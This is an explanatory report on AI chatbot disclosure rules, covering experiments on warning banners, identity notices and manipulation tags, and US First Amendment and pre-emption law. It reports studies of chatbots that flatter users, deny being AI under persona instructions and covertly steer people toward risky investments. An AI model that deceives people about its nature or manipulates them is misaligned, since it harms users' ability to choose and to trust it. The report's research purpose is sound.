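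The European code covers somewhat more of ordinary use. In their model reports, signatories must tell the AI Office which subjects the model should refuse to discuss and why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. They must always assess the risk of large-scale manipulation, and a single death can count as a serious incident. However, the code doesn't require them to report how often the model refuses harmless requests, and the AI Office receives far more information than the public does. The code also provides no information to users whose messages go to another model.

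Fable 5 shows how uneven disclosure requirements can be. The laws cover the dangers that its cybersecurity and biology safeguards address, so Anthropic has legal reasons to document those safeguards. The model's worse responses to conversations about suicide affect far more ordinary users, yet Anthropic seems to have disclosed them largely voluntarily.

### Attackers, trade secrets and candid records

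Companies can object that disclosure helps attackers. Anthropic raised a serious version of this objection when it explained its hidden safeguard, saying that a person who can see when a safeguard triggers can keep testing it. The company also warned that making the safeguard visible might lead to more harmless requests being flagged while it refined the classifiers. Yet Anthropic had made its cybersecurity and biology safeguards visible from the start, although misuse in those areas could do great damage. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours before launch looking for a general way to defeat the safeguards and didn't find one, though the UK AI Security Institute made some progress in a separate test.

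Most of what users need to know is of little use to an attacker. A provider can disclose that a safeguard exists, which subjects it covers and how many harmless requests it stops without revealing how it recognises dangerous ones. Disclosing how often it misses dangerous requests is riskier, because a breakdown by subject would show attackers where it is weakest. Providers could reasonably give that breakdown only to regulators and trusted testers.

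Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding how a company trains a model than for withholding what the model does to people. But some figures about a model's effects on people are also trade secrets. If Wren's maker published how many subscribers its evening messages bring back, a competitor would learn that the messages work. The company could give a regulator the exact figure and tell users only that the messages mainly bring back people who are trying to quit.

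Somebody also has to check that companies don't use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers would see a nearly complete risk report and state publicly whether they thought the redactions were reasonable. The review is required only if the report covers an extremely capable model and is "significantly redacted", and people within Anthropic's governance make that judgment. The company does share complete reports with many employees, who can object if the public version is misleading.

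Disclosure may also discourage people from writing down what they think, and this objection is harder to answer. If OpenAI had been required to publish every tester's comments on the GPT-4o update, a tester with a vague sense that something was off might have kept it to herself, and her manager might have preferred to discuss it by phone. Williams and Freund describe a related problem with Anthropic's old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

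A disclosure duty could avoid much of this by leaving the raw comments private and requiring a short record of each major decision. The record would list the options, the evidence and any unresolved disagreement, without naming the people who disagreed. For the GPT-4o update, it might have read: "Users preferred the new version. Some testers found its behavior slightly off. We have no test for sycophancy." A company could still leave out the sentence about testers, but the testers would know, and they would need a safe way to report the omission.

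## Do notices and reminders change what users believe or do?

Even a frank account of a release decision helps users only if it changes what they know, how much they trust the chatbot, how attached they feel or how much they use it. Legislators who require notices on companion chatbots worry mostly about attachment and heavy use, but researchers have mostly measured trust, usually after a single conversation.

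### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

A notice should matter most to someone who would otherwise be deceived. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 334 German students. Each spent about 15 minutes swapping answers to personal questions with an unseen partner. The partner's answers, prepared in advance, came from either real people or an early Google model writing as fictional students. Regardless of the source, the researchers told some participants that their partner was human and others that it was an AI.

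Students who thought they had an AI partner rated their closeness at 3.72 on a nine-step scale, compared with 4.17 for those who thought they had a human one, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Closeness still rose by about 1.0 point during the conversation when the partner was labelled an AI, compared with 1.2 points when the partner was labelled human. More than half of the final gap therefore seems to have existed before the personal questions began.

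Older research on bot disclosure gave mixed results. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt less heard when they believed an AI had answered them. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites customer service research in which labeling a bot didn't necessarily make it seem less helpful, because people cared more about whether it solved their problem.

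Most companion users already know they are talking to an AI, so the question for them is whether a notice has any other effect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to talk to a version of GPT-4o about a real personal conflict. The model had instructions to treat their actions as justified. Some participants saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, compared with no banner.

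This experiment comes close to testing the notice that New York requires. But the banner stayed on screen throughout one eight-turn conversation, while the law's reminders interrupt people after hours of use. The experiment also can't show how a reminder affects someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

### Warning people about flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested two stronger banners. One added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The other included that warning and said such behavior had harmed people's relationships and wellbeing. The table shows how each banner changed people's answers compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

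| Outcome | AI notice only | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeing it as objective | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | No clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
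| Believing oneself in the right | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

These changes are small. With a difference of 0.15, if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the warning would be less inclined to return about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. What people say about returning is also weaker evidence than whether they return.

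The warnings therefore made people think slightly less of the chatbot but left its advice about as influential as before. They may have helped a little by reducing people's belief that they were in the right. The best estimate is a reduction of 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, and the margins of error allow for up to 0.2. But mentioning the harms to relationships didn't make people any more willing to repair theirs.

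Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood, which the banners didn't change. People may also assume that a general warning applies to everyone else. The researchers cite an older experiment which found that flattery by humans influenced people even when they recognised it as insincere.

The main evidence in favour of such labels comes from other products. For example, fact-checkers' warnings make people less likely to believe and share false content. But someone can stop believing a false story about a politician without thinking any less of herself. If a chatbot has just told her she was right to cut off her best friend, taking the warning seriously means accepting that she may have behaved badly.

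### Warning people about mistakes

A warning about errors has a simpler job, because people generally want correct answers. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared that standard disclaimer with a much more thorough warning. All 500 US participants viewed the same five health conversations with a chatbot. For 116, the only warning was the disclaimer at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first worked through a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example, and rated how important each one was.

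People who read the cards trusted chatbots less for health information than the disclaimer group did, averaging 2.73 against 3.13 on a five-point scale. This difference of 0.45 standard deviations is far larger than the effect of any banner about flattery. Cards about health risks lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than cards about general risks. Explaining how a model produces its answers made no clear further difference.

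But the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Their confidence averaged 3.85, against 3.97 for people who saw only the disclaimer, though the difference could be chance. The effect also varied between users. People who knew more about AI were more confident after reading the cards than similar people who didn't see them, while people who don't enjoy analytical thinking were less confident.

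The effect also depended on what people wanted from the chatbot. The cards reduced their preference for it over a web search by about 0.3 standard deviations, both for medical questions and for help living with a condition. For emotional companionship, people preferred the chatbot whether or not they had read the cards. That makes sense, since people who want company aren't mainly worried about factual errors.

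Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether the cards helped people distinguish good answers from bad ones, so some participants may have become wary of both instead of learning when trust was appropriate. The experiment also doesn't show whether "AI can make mistakes" works, because every group saw a warning. Outside a study, few people would read a set of cards before asking ChatGPT about a rash.

An analysis of 127 papers on health campaigns and other public warnings, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that frightening messages generally work, but work better when they also explain what to do. This suggests that a short notice such as "check this dose with a pharmacist" would work better than a reminder that AI is fallible, though the idea would need to be tested on chatbot users.

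A chatbot can also flag particular answers as uncertain. Suppose 10 of its 100 answers are wrong, and a student has time to check 20. With only a general disclaimer, she picks 20 at random and finds two errors on average. If the chatbot flags 20 answers, and eight of the errors are among them, she can check those and find eight. But if the flags are unrelated to the errors, she still finds only two on average, and she may believe that the other 80 answers are correct.

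Test results are mixed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reviews experiments that highlighted uncertain passages or had the model state its uncertainty, and reports that some of these methods helped people rely on AI appropriately while others didn't. Longer explanations are not a safe substitute, because in research that Zhou and colleagues review, explanations made people rely on AI more without helping them spot its mistakes.

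### Could reminders make lonely users worse off?

The case for repeated reminders assumes that people become attached to chatbots partly because they forget they are talking to a machine. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) starts from the related idea that the more human a chatbot seems to people, the more it should affect how they interact with others. If so, making the chatbot seem less human should protect them from that effect.

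Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that people in relationships with chatbots become attached despite knowing that their companion isn't human, and that knowing this may even strengthen the attachment. People confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. In an interview with the radio station WUWM (2026), Laestadius added that people may reveal intimate things without the confidentiality that a doctor or lawyer would owe them.

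Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could distress users. Some users take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person. Telling an isolated man that his only source of support isn't human could make him feel more alone. In the most extreme case, they fear, reminding someone that the companion exists outside this reality could lead them to consider suicide to join it. They point to a young person who died by suicide and had written of wanting to join a chatbot.

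Good evidence, including the German experiment, supports the claim that people become attached to AI systems even when they know the systems are artificial. The claim about confiding is less certain. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid to reveal personal information. Frei and Sparzynski write that knowing a system is artificial can increase trust and openness, particularly among socially anxious people.

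Yet Alsaad and colleagues found the reverse when they asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor online and 3.85 with a chatbot. The gap between the chatbot and the online doctor could be due to chance. That comparison was also poor, because many people in the online doctor group thought they were dealing with a machine. The group's agreement with that statement averaged 5.12 on a seven-point scale.

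It is also unclear whether confiding in a chatbot creates the attachment. Kleinert and colleagues analysed 164 students who believed their partner was human. The students felt closer to partners who revealed more about themselves, but how much the students revealed had no significant link to closeness. If the same is true of companion chatbots, attachment may depend more on what the chatbot invents about itself than on what the user confides.

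All of these studies compare responses to a supposed AI with responses to a supposed human. Reminders go to users who already know they are talking to an AI, so the studies offer only indirect evidence about the effect of reminders. The warning about suicide is more speculative, since one person's message can't show that a reminder would have made things worse. The warning does justify testing reminders on isolated users before assuming they are harmless. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on how reminders affect dependence and how best to phrase them, according to Michigan State University (2026).

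Experts disagree about when to show reminders. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think that reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations and that providers should sometimes pause them. By contrast, Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends regular reminders instead of one-time notices. If a user writes that nobody else listens to her, a provider following the first approach might withhold the reminder, while one following the second would send it because of what she wrote.

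### Six short conversations a day

Laws that set a fixed interval avoid that judgment, but people who chat in short bursts can miss California's three-hour reminder, and a shorter interval doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose Karim used to talk to Wren for two and a half hours every evening, but now has six separate 25-minute conversations spread over the day. His total time is the same, but a reminder based on continuous use would never appear, even if it were set for every half hour. In a single evening session, he would have seen an hourly reminder twice.

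*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults perceive AI dependence, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot and how their behavior changes over time may be better signs of dependence than how long a session lasts. The study relies on what participants said about themselves, so it doesn't establish a threshold, but it does suggest that laws that base reminders on session length use the wrong measure.

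If the hourly reminder counted Karim's total time for the day instead, it would appear ten minutes into his third conversation and twenty minutes into his fifth. A notice at the start of every conversation would also reach him, but he would see it about 2,200 times a year and would probably stop reading it within a week.

A better-timed reminder, like China's pop-up for dependent users, would still repeat something he knows. A notice such as "You have opened Wren six times today, twice as often as in March" might be more informative, but it might also embarrass him into hiding his use from his family, or have no effect. The experiments on banners and cards did not test any notice like this.

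### Having the chatbot answer truthfully

Companies can leave out on-screen notices that a chatbot is an AI, and such notices don't work for phone calls. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the disclosure into the model itself, so that it says it is an AI whenever someone sincerely or casually asks. The model would always answer "Are you a human?" truthfully, but it could still say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which the paper treats as a question about the role the chatbot is playing. Users could then role-play without interruptions and still check whether they were talking to an AI whenever they wanted.

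They tested six models in text conversations, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek model. Each model answered 20 versions of the question under 35 different sets of instructions, ten times over, for 7,000 replies in all. An evasive answer counted as a failure. The results depended heavily on the instructions:

- As an ordinary assistant, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, though Hume's EVI did so much less often.
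- With a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most models.
- With an added instruction to stay in character, it fell further.
- With an instruction never to admit to being an AI, every model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time.

When the instructions told the model to hide that it was an AI, the disclosure rate stayed below 25%, even with an added line telling it always to disclose. GPT-4o disclosed this more often in voice conversations than in text, but EVI showed no consistent difference, so a provider can't assume that test results from one format apply to the other.

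Gausen and colleagues therefore want developers to train the behavior into their models or attach a filter that detects the question. Either would be harder for a start-up to switch off than a label, though a company that downloads an open model could still retrain it. The tests used single questions in English, and several of the models are now old. Newer models may do better, but in the design-code test by Huang and colleagues, even Grok-4.7 often failed to correct users who seemed to treat it as a real person.

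The proposal does nothing for people who never ask whether they are talking to an AI. A mother who hears her son's cloned voice begging for ransom money is unlikely to ask. Karim has no reason to ask either, because he already knows Wren is an AI. A truthful answer protects people who suspect they are being deceived, but the researchers measured only how often models answered truthfully, not how those answers affected people.

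### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

Telling people a chatbot's aim seems to have much more effect than telling them what it is. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 US participants sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about savings towards risky investments. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a tag they could open to see the manipulative words, the name of the tactic and the aim it might serve.

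Without these disclosures, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a scale from 0 to 100. The disclosures cut this shift by 78%, to 3.3 points, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also reduced people's trust in the chatbot's intentions from 5.02 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale, and had a smaller effect on whether people planned to follow its advice. Even so, about 40% of people's messages showed no resistance, and under 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

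Several differences could explain why this worked when the flattery banner didn't. The tags pointed to particular sentences, while the banner made a general statement. The notice also suggested that the chatbot had an agenda, which is a more serious charge than being too agreeable. And Smith and colleagues chose topics on which people held weak beliefs, whereas people's wish to think well of themselves worked against the banner. Comparing the two experiments can't establish which difference mattered.

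The form of the disclosure also affected whether people used it. In early interviews with 12 people, participants opened tags inside the conversation but largely ignored a detailed panel beside it, which some found overwhelming. The researchers replaced the panel with a short summary modelled on a food nutrition label. They didn't test the summary, the tags and the initial warning separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the benefit.

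Outsiders would struggle to protect users of a real product with the same labels. The researchers could label each tactic because they had made the chatbot plan its tactics before it replied. When they asked another model to identify tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human readers barely more often than chance. Even the provider may not have such a plan if its companion chatbot learned a tactic from user ratings.

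The experiment also didn't measure attachment or use. It lasted for one conversation, and participants had to send at least seven messages, so they couldn't show their distrust by leaving early. Everyone trusted AI assistants in general less after learning about the manipulation, and the belief that such assistants have users' interests at heart fell further among those who had seen the disclosures. Disclosures could therefore also make people warier of honest products.

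Almost no research tests the disclosures that users of real AI companions lack. If Wren's maker told Karim which users its evening messages bring back, he might turn them off, or he might trust the company more for admitting it and leave them on. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which labels presenting an AI system as trustworthy increased trust, and certificates made people less vigilant. These experiments also don't show what users would do if a provider disclosed a trade-off, such as OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o.

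A provider could test the effect of its notices by showing randomly chosen users different statements and comparing how attached they feel and how often they return. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. If one user in twenty is seriously isolated, detecting an effect of that size among those users would take about 14,000 people per group. A large provider could enrol that many in an afternoon, but it would have to follow them for months.

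## Can a government lawfully compel these statements?

In the United States, a provider that objects to a required notice can ask a court to block the law. The First Amendment stops governments from silencing people, and courts also read it as limiting when governments can force people to make statements, which lawyers call compelled speech. Companies have this protection too. In 1977, the Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his number plate. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for large internet companies, relies on that case in a lawsuit against Minnesota, quoting the "right to refrain from speaking at all".

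Governments can still compel some statements, such as the list of ingredients on a food packet. How easily they can do so depends on which of three tests a judge applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe them:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government needs a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, and few laws survive.
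- Intermediate scrutiny, from the 1980 case *Central Hudson*, applies to commercial speech. The government's interest must be substantial, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, from 1985, applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most survive.

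A company that wants to avoid a notice will therefore argue that the notice isn't commercial speech or, if that fails, that its content is disputed.

### How the lenient test became narrower

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require him to disclose this undisputed fact about his own service, which corrected a misleading impression.

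*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) involved pregnancy centers that oppose abortion. California required licensed centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own and because abortion is a controversial topic.

The court also ruled against a second notice, which required unlicensed centers to disclose only that they had no medical license. Although this was a plain fact, California hadn't shown that people were confused about it, and the notice ran to 29 words in as many as 13 languages, which could drown out a center's own advertisement. A court can therefore reject a requirement to make a true and simple statement if the state can't show a need for it or demands too much space.

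Since then, judges have disagreed about what counts as controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a 2019 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The ruling let a city require shops to warn that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. Courts later blocked cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some fried and roasted foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. A minority of judges would apply *Zauderer* only to disclosures that correct misleading advertising.

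### Reports on contested subjects

California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year on how their policies dealt with subjects such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, according to FIRE's *X Corp. v. Bonta*. X, formerly Twitter, sued, but the trial judge applied the *Zauderer* test and upheld the law. He reasoned that a report isn't controversial merely because its subject is, according to Daily Journal's *California's business reporting law for social media companies raises First Amendment issues*.

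The Ninth Circuit disagreed in September 2024. The judges concluded that the law made each company reveal "its policy opinion about contentious issues", including what counts as hate speech (quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, 2024). They held that these disclosures weren't commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, but suggested that a state could still require companies to publish their existing policies. California settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the contested reporting requirements.

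A ruling from a few weeks earlier may matter more for chatbots. Another California law required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, plan how to reduce the risk and give the state their reports on request. The Ninth Circuit blocked that requirement too, because it forced companies to give "highly subjective opinions about content-related harms to children". The reports went only to the attorney general, so the First Amendment can apply even when users never see the information.

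California's new chatbot law for children, Adam's Law, also requires a risk assessment. The state could argue that this assessment is different because it covers replies from the operator's own product, not other people's posts, and requires test results. An operator could answer that deciding which replies harm a child is just as subjective. The operator's argument would be stronger if courts treated those replies as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in a case against Character.AI declined to decide whether chatbot replies are speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

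### Warnings about social media

A 2024 Colorado law required platforms to give minors a notice similar in many ways to a chatbot reminder. The notice had to tell them about the effects of social media on the developing brain and on health, using information supported by peer-reviewed research. Platforms could design their own notice or show a pop-up after a minor's use reached one hour in a day, or at night, and repeat it every half hour. Because the pop-up option counted total daily use, it would also have reached teenagers who use an app in short bursts.

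Judge William Martínez blocked the requirement in November 2025, before it took effect. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he applied strict scrutiny because he found that the notices weren't commercial speech. He reasoned that they weren't advertisements, that they concerned social media in general rather than one product, and that companies had no economic motive to show them. Colorado let companies choose their own words, but he thought this made no difference because the requirement still forced them to speak.

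Two of his three reasons would count against almost any warning. A cigarette maker, for example, has no economic motive to mention cancer, and its warning isn't an advertisement for cigarettes. The remaining reason is more useful for drafting a chatbot disclosure, which can describe a particular product.

Supporters and critics disagreed about whether the Colorado notice was factual. *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado Amid Challenge* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes a brief in which 18 attorneys general defended "fact-based notices". The Center for Democracy & Technology and other digital rights groups argued that the message was "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (MediaPost, 2026). Colorado dropped its appeal on 2 December 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026) from WLF,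 a legal group that had filed a brief against the law. The injunction therefore stands, but the appeals court won't issue a ruling for other states to follow.

Similar laws are being challenged elsewhere. Minnesota's was on hold on 1 July 2026 (Hoggard, 2026, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*), and the state was still defending it in August. NetChoice has sued to block California's AB 56, which it says would make websites "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). NetChoice sued New York over a comparable law on 13 November.

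A court can block a required warning even if it treats the warning as commercial speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court accepted that the health warnings Texas required on pornography sites were commercial speech, but blocked them because the health claims were too controversial. Under the court's definition, which Martínez quotes, a statement is uncontroversial if nobody can dispute its truth in good faith on the evidence and it isn't an integral part of a live political or moral debate.

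### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The closest case about AI itself, xAI's suit to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it, has gone better for the state so far. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of a model's training data, covering 12 topics such as the data's sources, whether it includes personal information and when the developer collected it.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries the law requires as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For example, someone might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it, and Bernal saw "nothing political" in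 that.

He was inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he didn't apply the *Zauderer* test because the case had little to do with misleading advertising. He used intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that it would do so later if evidence showed that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law demanded too much.

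Bernal therefore asked whether the information helps people decide what to use, while Martínez asked whether the statement resembles an advertisement. A disclosure of how often a chatbot invents medical advice would do well on Bernal's test but badly on most of Martínez's.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The court will decide only whether to block the law while the case continues, but its ruling could still settle which test applies to many AI disclosures.

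The summaries companies have published so far are quite general. OpenAI's mentions public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Because the law asks only for a high-level summary, it is easier to defend as a light burden, but xAI can also use the published summaries as evidence that they are of little use.

### Three sentences, three levels of risk

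Suppose a state wanted every chatbot to show one of the sentences below.

| Sentence | What a provider could dispute | Likely test | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is an AI." | How often it must appear | *Zauderer* | Low |
| "This model errs in some answers." | Little, unless the state adds a figure | *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny | Low to moderate |
| "This product is designed to make you emotionally attached." | Its intent, the effect and the implied harm | Intermediate or strict scrutiny | High |

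An identity notice is easiest to defend where it prevents deception. California's notice for adults, which is required only where a reasonable person would be misled, resembles the one in *Zauderer*. New York's notice also goes to people who already know they are talking to an AI. A company could compare it with the notice for unlicensed pregnancy centers and ask what confusion the state is correcting. It could also cite the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a banner with the same message had no detectable effect. A court would probably still uphold New York's notice, because one line every three hours hardly interferes with anything the company wants to say, but a notice every five minutes would be much harder to defend.

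A warning that a chatbot can make errors is true of every model, and OpenAI already shows a similar one voluntarily. The legal risk rises when the state requires a more useful statement. If the state required "This chatbot gets 8% of medication questions wrong", the provider could object that the test used unusually hard questions or an old version of the model. The provider would have less to dispute if the statement were "In a March test of 100 medication questions, this chatbot answered eight incorrectly", because it would be reporting a result without having to agree that the result represents ordinary use.

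The sentence about attachment requires a company to admit to a motive. That may be accurate for some companion apps, but a general assistant may have learned to flatter without anyone intending it. The claimed effect is also disputable, since the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that the sentence could be true of simulated affection but false of memory. The sentence also implies that attachment is bad for users, which researchers haven't established for the average adult.

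Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges may be implicitly distinguishing between disclosures that explain how a product works and those that suggest it is harmful. They advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. For the imaginary app Wren, a factual disclosure might be: "In our four-week trial, people who used the warmer voice felt more attached." Wren's maker might still object to publishing that, but it would find it hard to argue that its own trial result was the government's opinion.

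Another reason to prefer specific facts is that a state may depend on the company to disclose them. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court pointed out that California could have advertised its services itself. A state can likewise run its own campaign warning that chatbots may encourage dependence, so it has less need to make companies deliver that message. But it can't publicize the result of Wren's trial unless Wren's maker discloses it.

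### Have companies challenged the chatbot laws?

NetChoice, the best-known challenger of state internet laws, doesn't seem to have sued over companion chatbots yet. Its website, where *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced the November lawsuit, listed 27 cases. Several concerned warning labels, but none was identified as a challenge to a chatbot law. Other companies or groups could bring one. NetChoice usually sues shortly before a law takes effect and may do so again. New York's ban on unsafe features for minors starts on 1 January 2027.

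The identity notices aren't an obvious first target for a lawsuit, since they cost little and a company that fought them would appear to want to deceive people. The limits on what a chatbot may say to children are more open to challenge. For example, New York bars a chatbot from presenting replies to minors as its own opinions, and a company could challenge that rule as a restriction on speech rather than as compelled speech.

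### Would a federal rule replace state disclosures?

A state disclosure law can satisfy the First Amendment and still fall if a valid federal law overrides it, which lawyers call pre-emption. President Trump tried to move towards a single national rule with an executive order on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It gave instructions to several parts of the government:

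- The Justice Department was to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The president's advisers were to recommend legislation for a national framework.

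The order can't repeal a state law by itself. Congress can pre-empt state laws, and so can an agency using powers Congress has given it. The FCC mainly regulates telephone, broadcasting and other communications networks, and no statute clearly gives it authority over AI models. A federal standard would also compel speech, so a company could challenge it with the arguments xAI is using against California.

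The order, however, tells the president's advisers not to propose overriding lawful state protections for children. This gives Adam's Law and New York's limits on features for minors some political protection that New York's notice to adults and California's training-data law lack.

Almost a year later, the main state disclosure rules are still in place. California's training-data law remained enforceable at the end of November 2026, and xAI's case against it rests on the Constitution rather than a federal disclosure standard. California and New York have enacted new chatbot laws since the order. Congress has not passed a general override of state AI laws or a national disclosure rule to replace them.

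Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan House bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure requirements for the most important models. Developers would have to disclose where their training data comes from, how they train the models and whether they collect data from users. As described, the bill wouldn't require companies to disclose which features create attachment.

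The case for one national rule is strongest when governments ask for numbers. Suppose California measured the share of wrong answers and New York measured the share of 20-question conversations with at least one wrong answer. If errors were independent, a provider could truthfully report 3% in California and 46% in New York for the same chatbot. One federal method would make it easier for users to compare products and spare start-ups from paying for two sets of tests.

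Differences between notice requirements are less of a burden, because a provider that reminds all users hourly also satisfies a three-hour rule if the wording fits both laws. Providers can often follow the strictest version nationwide, though companies object that this lets one large state set policy for the whole country.

One argument for state rules is that they already exist. If Congress overrode them before agreeing on a replacement, adults in New York would lose their identity notice. States can also try different approaches while the evidence is limited. For example, researchers could compare how California's and New York's rules on memory for minors work in practice, which they couldn't do under a single national rule.

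Cigarette warnings support this caution, since the federal law that required a weak national label also banned stronger state and local ones. A federal AI law could avoid that outcome by setting a common method for measuring model errors and users' emotional attachment while letting states decide which results companies must show to users.

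## What happens when a provider stays silent or misleads?

A provider that misleads users is easier to sue than one that says nothing. If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers when it knows otherwise, a state can sue under long-standing consumer-protection laws, but the state usually needs a statute that required disclosure if the company said nothing about teenagers. A harmed user can also sue for failure to warn.

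### What the statutes charge

The chatbot laws set fairly modest amounts, but each law multiplies them by something different.

| Law | Who can bring a case | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Anyone a violation injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Adam's Law, civil penalties | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, or $15,000 for an intentional one |
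| Adam's Law, private suits | A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf | Actual damages |
| New York's 2025 notice law | The attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| EU AI Act, missing identity notice | National authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's SB 243 entitles injured users to at least $1,000 per violation plus attorney's fees, but it doesn't define a violation. Suppose a companion app passes its characters off as real people and never shows the identity notice. A California user spends $400 on the app and has three conversations a day with one of the characters for 90 days. If the missing notice is a single violation, she can recover $1,000. If each day counts as a violation, the minimum is $90,000, and if each conversation counts, it is $270,000.

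With 10,000 users like her, the company would owe between $10 million and $2.7 billion for leaving out one sentence. A judge would probably be reluctant to award the highest figure, because the US Constitution limits damages that are grossly out of proportion to the harm. But the company can't know in advance how much the judge would award.

New York's notice law sets penalties by the day, so the most its attorney general could seek for a 90-day violation is $1.35 million, whether the app has 10,000 users or ten million. That might close a start-up, but it would be a negligible amount for OpenAI. S9051B, the state's law on features for minors, can't lead to any penalties until January 2027.

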